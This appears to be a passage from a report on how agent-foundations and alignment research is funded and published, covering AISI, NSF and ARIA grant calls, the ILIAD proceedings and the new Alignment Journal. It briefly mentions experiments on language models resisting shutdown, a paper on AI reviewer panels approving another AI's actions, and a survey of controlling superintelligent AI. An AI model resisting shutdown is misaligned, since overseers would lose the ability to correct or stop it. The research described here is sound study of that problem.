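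Some work related to agent foundations has won public grants through ordinary peer review. The Australian Research Council partly funded Elliot Catt's doctoral thesis on AIXI, and the European Research Council funded the Future of Humanity Institute's project on decisions under radical uncertainty. Researchers could describe both projects in terms that existing fields used. Panels presumably rejected other proposals of this sort, but councils rarely publish rejected applications, so nobody can say how many there were or why they failed.

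If a call for proposals makes relevance to alignment its first criterion, as AISI's did, reviewers can't reject a proposal simply for being about alignment. Naming the subject also attracts applicants who would otherwise send their best idea elsewhere. AISI received more than 800 applications, which suggests that a lack of interested researchers was not the main problem, although the offer of up to £1 million surely attracted some people who had never thought about alignment before.

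The wording of a call also matters. NSF named safety, asked for the design and implementation of systems, and funded machine learning. ARIA described the mathematical objects it wanted and got many researchers who already worked on them. None of the three calls named agent foundations, so none directly tests what would happen if one did.

The lack of a call for proposals seems to be the larger obstacle for problems that can already be stated precisely. For example, a theorist with a well-defined question about cooperation between programs could meet AISI's criteria and explain the work to a panel of computer scientists. A call would do less for someone still looking for the right question. Even a sympathetic panel would find it hard to compare two such proposals, and a funder that pays by milestone would have trouble deciding when to pay.

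A council could judge this second kind of proposal mainly on the applicant, fund them for five years and ask for a report at the end. Some fellowships come close to that. But the panel would then rely on earlier achievements, which favours people who have already succeeded in another field over a student whose only work so far is in agent foundations.

### When priorities change

Critics of programmes like these can object that governments lose interest in them. A standing programme in logic or epistemology will probably still accept proposals in ten years, but a minister or an agency can end a special programme at any time.

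The record so far gives this some support. NSF archived its programme after two deadlines. When AISI announced its winners, it said applications for another round would open in summer 2026, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme that year as unlikely. AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. An earlier academic grant scheme, on how society can withstand the risks of AI, used ordinary peer review with more than 150 outside reviewers and made 20 awards from over 300 applications, according to AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience*.

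ARIA changed its plans most visibly. It had intended to give £18 million to a new nonprofit to develop the machine learning side of the gatekeeper. It cancelled that plan in late 2025, put the money into mathematical tools, and later narrowed the planned applications to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA's first cybersecurity call closed in July 2026, and it then opened another for teams that build critical software with machine-checked proofs.

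Ammann gives two reasons why the programme changed its aims: AI had advanced faster than its designers expected, and countries had become less likely to agree in time on using gatekeepers. The change was not due to a new government. Any public programme tied to a forecast about AI may also have to change its aims before a doctoral student could finish a thesis on the old ones.

The theory teams fared well under the changes, as ARIA kept their contracts, funding and objectives and increased its spending on the tools they work on. Two or three years of secure funding also lets a researcher publish the preliminary results that an ordinary panel will want to see next time. This is probably the best argument for special programmes, but it holds only if the researcher has an ordinary panel to apply to afterwards. Safeguarded AI is due to finish at the end of 2027, when a student who began a four-year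 doctorate on one of its theory projects in autumn 2024 would still have most of a year to go.

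## Building a journal for the field

Grant panels and tenure committees look at where an applicant has published. Much of the work in agent foundations has appeared on an internet forum or a preprint server. Since 2024, a group of alignment researchers has been trying to provide a refereed alternative. They began with the proceedings of a small conference, then founded the Alignment Journal, which opened to all authors in October 2026.

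Some people on the forums doubted that peer review was worth having. In the discussion of *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, an earlier proposal, one participant complained that research confined to preprints and the Alignment Forum rarely gets deep feedback. Another, who had published a few physics papers, replied that journals hadn't provided it either. They said the only useful comment any referee had made was about a typo in an equation, and the rest was gatekeeping.

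### Two issues of conference proceedings

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, brought about 120 people to Berkeley for a week from 28 August 2024. Several people had warned the organisers that publishing proceedings would be an enormous amount of work. The organisers went ahead with the proceedings because a conference followed by a journal had helped to start other fields, including game theory.

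The organisers released nine papers more than eight months later, a delay they called "silly", and thought two months should be the maximum. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, assigned at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. If a field has five equally common specialisms, two random reviewers will both come from outside the author's specialism 64 per cent of the time. The organisers also found it hard to apply a consistent standard. They had mainly worried that too few people would submit, but enough did, and they thought the overall quality was good.

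The organisers hoped to bring together two groups with low opinions of each other. Some academics complain that alignment research is sloppy, reinvents existing work, neglects the literature, avoids the strongest criticism and lapses into hubris. Some alignment researchers think academics are unacceptably slow, avoid the hard problems, care too much about credentials, rarely criticise misleading work in public and can't abandon approaches that have failed. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these complaints but thought they were often aimed at the wrong targets.

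The complaint about neglected literature has some support, since a reviewer in 2016 found that MIRI had missed earlier work on delayed feedback. The complaint about slowness is also fair, but no academic publisher was responsible for ILIAD's eight months. Finding someone who can follow a difficult paper and getting them to finish reading it takes time at any venue.

For the second issue, ILIAD's organisers planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an unusually good one, whether or not it was favourable. They wanted reviewers to judge whether a paper was worth writing and whether any other venue could review it much better, instead of the usual question of whether it was novel enough to deserve publication. They said they would love to see a paper that simply collected and compared definitions of "agent".

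The issue accompanied ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the series. According to the Alignment Journal, reviewing cost about $850 a paper, which covered two and a half reviews at an average of $300 each and $100 for a reviewer to write a public abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to answer authors after the conference ended. When the organisers described this, they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers. The conference deadline may have sped up the first reports more than the money did.

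### What a reviewer's abstract adds

Each paper in the second issue had an abstract by its author and another by one of its reviewers. The reviewer was supposed to write what a reader would most want to know before starting the paper, including its weaknesses. The organisers had feared arguments between authors and reviewers over the wording, but there were very few.

Abram Demski's contribution is a good test because its main result is arguably a definition. It concerns updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory in which an agent follows the plan that would have looked best before it observed anything. Demski wanted to know when such an agent would choose not to rewrite itself, given the chance. He first had to define which decision problems are fair, meaning they penalise agents only for what they decide.

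Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, thought this account of fairness was perhaps its more significant contribution. He explains that Demski proves two main results. In certain fair problems, an agent that trusts itself to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. Under further conditions, that trust is self-fulfilling, so the agent is right to have it.

Herrmann then points out that the theorems need strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. He also notes a problem with the formalism, which treats two copies that see different colours like one agent that might see either. This suits updateless and functional theories but fits less well with theories in which an agent acts on what it has learned. He warns readers that the proofs may seem anticlimactic, because the contribution is "conceptual clarification through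 formalization rather than surprising theorems".

Schwarz had made a similar objection to Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of fairness in a referee's report, but such reports normally stay private. ODYSSEY published the caveat alongside the paper, so a philosopher could learn in two minutes what the definition was useful for and whom it would not persuade.

Another reviewer called a result about random neural networks a fairly straightforward extension of known theory, but still useful. A referee at a selective venue might have rejected the paper because the extension was straightforward.

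### How the Alignment Journal reviews papers

The Alignment Journal kept the reviewers' abstracts, which it now calls review summaries, and proposed higher pay. Under one suggested scale, a reviewer would receive

$$q\,(100 + 20 \times \text{pages}) + 100 \times \text{weeks early} + 300 \text{ for writing the summary}$$

dollars, where *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, and "early" means before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, two weeks early, would earn $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the summary. The organisers thought an average of about $3,000 a paper was reasonable, since they estimate that a typical research paper in the United States costs at least $50,000 to produce.

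The payment scale gives editors on a budget a reason to prefer short papers. The organisers think this can be appropriate because long papers take more of a reviewer's time. They worry more that reviewers will dispute the editors' judgement of quality, or that other academics will see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. Some of the best-qualified reviewers can't take the money, including most staff at the UK AI Security Institute and students on American education visas. The organisers intend to let reviewers send their fee to a charity instead, though they admit this is a much weaker incentive.

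Anyone can offer to review a paper listed on the journal's website. This is unusual, though *SciPost Physics* also lists papers under review and invites any researcher to send a report. Letting reviewers volunteer should help with the mismatches in ILIAD's first issue. The public list has a drawback for authors, because if a paper disappears from it and is never published, readers can infer that the journal rejected it or the author withdrew it.

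Authors must post a preprint on one of five standard servers before they submit, unless the server doesn't accept that type of paper. One of the five is PhilPapers, which philosophers use. A forum post isn't enough, so its author has to turn it into a paper first.

The journal is also archival, meaning its version of an article is the permanent, citable record and authors can't publish the same work in another journal or conference. ILIAD's proceedings had no such restriction. The organisers changed this partly because academics respect archival publications more, but they recognised that authors might not want to commit good work to an unproven journal.

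Authors can submit a substantially extended version of a conference paper to the Alignment Journal, but the journal says that adding missing proofs, for example, isn't enough. Logical induction, which appeared at TARK without its proofs, would therefore need further results or analysis. The full preprint might well meet that standard, but the reviewers would decide.

### Claims that don't depend on a model

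The Alignment Journal judges a paper mainly on three criteria.

- **Correctness.** Proofs have to be right and arguments sound, and authors have to give serious caveats suitable prominence, in the abstract if necessary.
- **Insight.** The paper has to improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. It need not be new in the usual sense, so a good synthesis or a translation of ideas between fields can qualify.
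- **Value.** For at least some alignment researchers, the paper should be the most valuable thing they could read now. It isn't enough that somebody might find it useful one day.

The journal would not have been an easy way around the objections of 2016. MIRI's paper on delayed answers would have failed on correctness until its authors repaired the proof, and *Inductive Coherence* might have failed on value, because its reviewers saw no reason to want the properties it guaranteed.

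Editors also require that a paper's main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. Thornley's theorems about shutdown meet this requirement because they don't mention a model. Thorstad discusses an experiment on how often particular language models resist shutdown, and the percentages alone would be of little interest if nobody could run those models any more.

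An experiment can still support or test a general claim. For instance, Thornley and his colleagues trained agents in small games to check a proposal that doesn't depend on those agents. The journal also invites rigorous empirical studies of misalignment in frontier AI systems, which is a little hard to reconcile with the deletion rule. Presumably authors have to use those systems as evidence for a more general claim.

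Editors will normally reject a benchmark, a new dataset or a training trick without sending it to reviewers. They will do the same with an interpretability paper that reports findings about a model's internals but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Machine learning conferences accept much of this work, so the journal isn't competing with them for most of it.

### Who runs the journal

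Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national science agency, manages the journal with Jess Riedel, a research scientist at NTT Research. Eight senior editors decide on papers, usually after another editor has handled the reviews. Among them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell is at MIT, Andrew Saxe is at University College London, and Benjamin Van Roy is at Stanford and also leads a team at Google DeepMind. Tim Rudner is at the University of Toronto and is chief scientist of a company. The others are Jan Kulveit, who founded the group in Prague, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, both at nonprofits.

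The seven advisers, who have no say over individual papers, are Scott Aaronson, Paul Christiano, Vincent Conitzer, Marcus Hutter, Jacob Tsimerman, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving, who co-founded the alignment nonprofit Resolution. Nearly every research group in the earlier sections of this report has a past or present member on one of the two boards. That gives the journal experienced editors, but they will often know the authors, and the field is small enough for conflicts of interest to be common.

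Philanthropy funds the journal, and authors pay nothing. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools gifts from several donors, paid for the first year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added some support. Principles of Intelligence, the nonprofit behind ILIAD, currently handles the journal's finances, though the organisers expect to form a separate nonprofit. A university press could support a journal through a few years of low funding, but a journal with only one year of secured funding has to keep raising money from donors.

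### The first submissions

The organisers first invited selected authors, then opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as planned. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced the opening in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October. The journal's homepage then showed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewer places filled. Two papers had no reviewer yet, which suggests that pay and self-nomination had not solved the problem of finding reviewers, although the journal had only just opened.

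One of the four illustrates the deletion rule well. Its authors ask whether a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions when none of the reviewers fully shares a person's goals. Let *u* be how much better off a proposal makes the person, compared with a safe default, and let *rᵢ* be the same for reviewer *i*. A panel that must be unanimous is safe if, for every possible proposal,

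$$u = \sum_i w_i r_i + s, \qquad w_i \ge 0,\quad s \ge 0.$$

If every reviewer honestly approves, none of the *rᵢ* is negative, so *u* can't be negative. The paper reports a proof that the panel can ignore up to *k* disapprovals exactly when an equation of this kind still holds after any *k* reviewers leave.

Suppose a person cares equally about speed and safety, and has one reviewer that cares only about speed and another that cares only about safety. Any proposal they both approve is good for the person, or at least harmless. But if one approval is enough, a proposal that gains 5 in speed and loses 8 in safety will pass, leaving the person 3 worse off. With two reviewers of each kind, the panel can safely ignore one disapproval, because both safety reviewers would object to that proposal.

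Another submission is closer to agent foundations. Earlier work had shown that an agent that performs nearly optimally across enough tasks must contain a model of its world, and that an outsider could approximately reconstruct the model by questioning the agent. The proof assumed that the agent could see everything relevant and never acted at random. The new paper claims to drop both assumptions. Of the remaining two papers, one uses theorems to study how a slightly wrong measure of human values can lead to catastrophe, and the other is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI.

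### Speculative philosophy

When the organisers first announced the journal, a reader asked whether it would accept very speculative philosophy, meaning work that tries to make progress on what really matters but may be unclear even to its author. The reader thought most of the key questions in alignment were philosophical.

One of the organisers replied that a new technical journal would take a risk by also publishing papers in fields with less objective criteria, because appearing even slightly lacking in rigour could hurt it early on. The journal might have separate mathematical, empirical and philosophical sections, but these would be difficult to get right, and it couldn't review any subject well without a good editor for it. The organiser acknowledged that judgements of importance are subjective even in pure mathematics, and saw no point in founding a journal that excluded the work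 that mattered.

The Alignment Journal later published a broader scope than this exchange suggested. It includes decision theory, agent foundations and moral philosophy, and specifically metaethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether anything makes them true). A paper doesn't need a theorem if it makes a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong".

Suppose a philosopher argues that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is morally right and then do it. A referee can ask what "sufficiently intelligent" means and look for a counterexample, such as an agent that knows what is right and doesn't care. If the argument survived, the philosopher could probably publish it in the journal. An essay that tries five ways of asking what a value is without settling on one would be much harder to publish, because a referee couldn't say what would count against it. The reader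 who had asked about speculative philosophy conceded that some of the essays they had in mind probably couldn't go in a journal, though they might contain a good paper a fifth as long.

This affects a lot of forum work, since researchers often post an idea to find out what they mean by it. The editors will also normally reject research agendas and position essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now they are unlikely to review papers on governance or AI's effects on society. Kulveit, who now helps edit the journal, wrote a paper on gradual disempowerment with colleagues that could have trouble getting in, though a major conference accepted it as a position paper.

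The journal's editors want papers on failed attempts to formalise an idea, provided the author can explain why they failed. Few philosophy or computer science referees would see much use for these papers. But a researcher who has spent two years on a definition and found that it can't work has learned something that could save other people the same two years, and could now publish it.

### Whether departments will count it

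The journal plans to meet the formal requirements, with permanent identifiers for its articles and a registered serial number. These put articles into library databases, but they won't persuade a promotion committee that has never heard of the journal. The committee will rely on outside letters, so a paper will count if professors the department respects say that it is good and that the journal is selective. Having editors at MIT, Stanford and University College London should help in computer science, but probably less in philosophy, where a committee can compare the paper with others in *Philosophical Studies*.

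A new journal can win recognition fairly quickly, but not necessarily quickly enough for a young academic. The Alignment Journal's organisers regard *Quantum* as probably the most successful new physics journal of the past 20 years, a reputation it earned within about ten years of its launch. An assistant professor has about six years before a tenure decision, and has to submit papers well before then. *Quantum* also served physicists who already had posts, students and senior colleagues to vouch for them, all of which are scarce in agent foundations.

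The big machine learning conferences offer recognition immediately. ICLR, one of the largest, reports that it accepted 27.4 per cent of valid submissions for its 2026 meeting (5,355 of 19,525). Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers, and the organisers rejected several hundred for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 39 per cent of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, but 27.4 per cent is the better guide for someone thinking of submitting, because many authors presumably withdrew after bad reviews.

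About 18,000 reviewers wrote more than 76,000 reviews for ICLR, roughly four each. The organisers had to look for reviews written entirely by language models and for papers that cited nonexistent works. Somebody exploited a flaw in the review software and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reviewers then reported threats and attempts at collusion. The organisers reset the scores and assigned new people to oversee every paper. They found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years. Computer science departments will almost certainly keep giving credit for ICLR papers.

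Conferences are also testing whether AI can do part of the work. AAAI, another large conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions a clearly labelled AI review for less than a dollar a paper, according to the Alignment Journal's overview of existing experiments. People who answered a survey rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures, with one of the biggest advantages in finding technical errors. The AI reviews were weak at judging whether a paper was novel or significant. A tool like this might have caught the gaps in MIRI's proof, but would have been much less help in judging whether a definition was worth having. The journal plans to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, and to use language models to find suitable reviewers in neighbouring fields.

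Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about conference deadlines. The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) has always published the papers from its field's annual conference, but it used to review them all at once. Its organisers found that this led them to choose reviewers by availability, not necessarily expertise. On 29 October it began taking papers year-round, and authors whose papers it accepts in time will still present them at the next conference. Poor matching of reviewers to papers is evidently a problem even in a field with many more reviewers than agent foundations has.

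A junior computer scientist with a short theorem about assistance games should probably still send it to a conference, and a junior philosopher with a paper on incomplete preferences should try a philosophy journal first. Archival status forces them to choose one venue, and the established one is safer. The Alignment Journal is therefore likely to attract two kinds of paper at first, those that no other venue is equipped to review and those by people who no longer need the credit. It needs the second kind to build a reputation that would help researchers who write the first.
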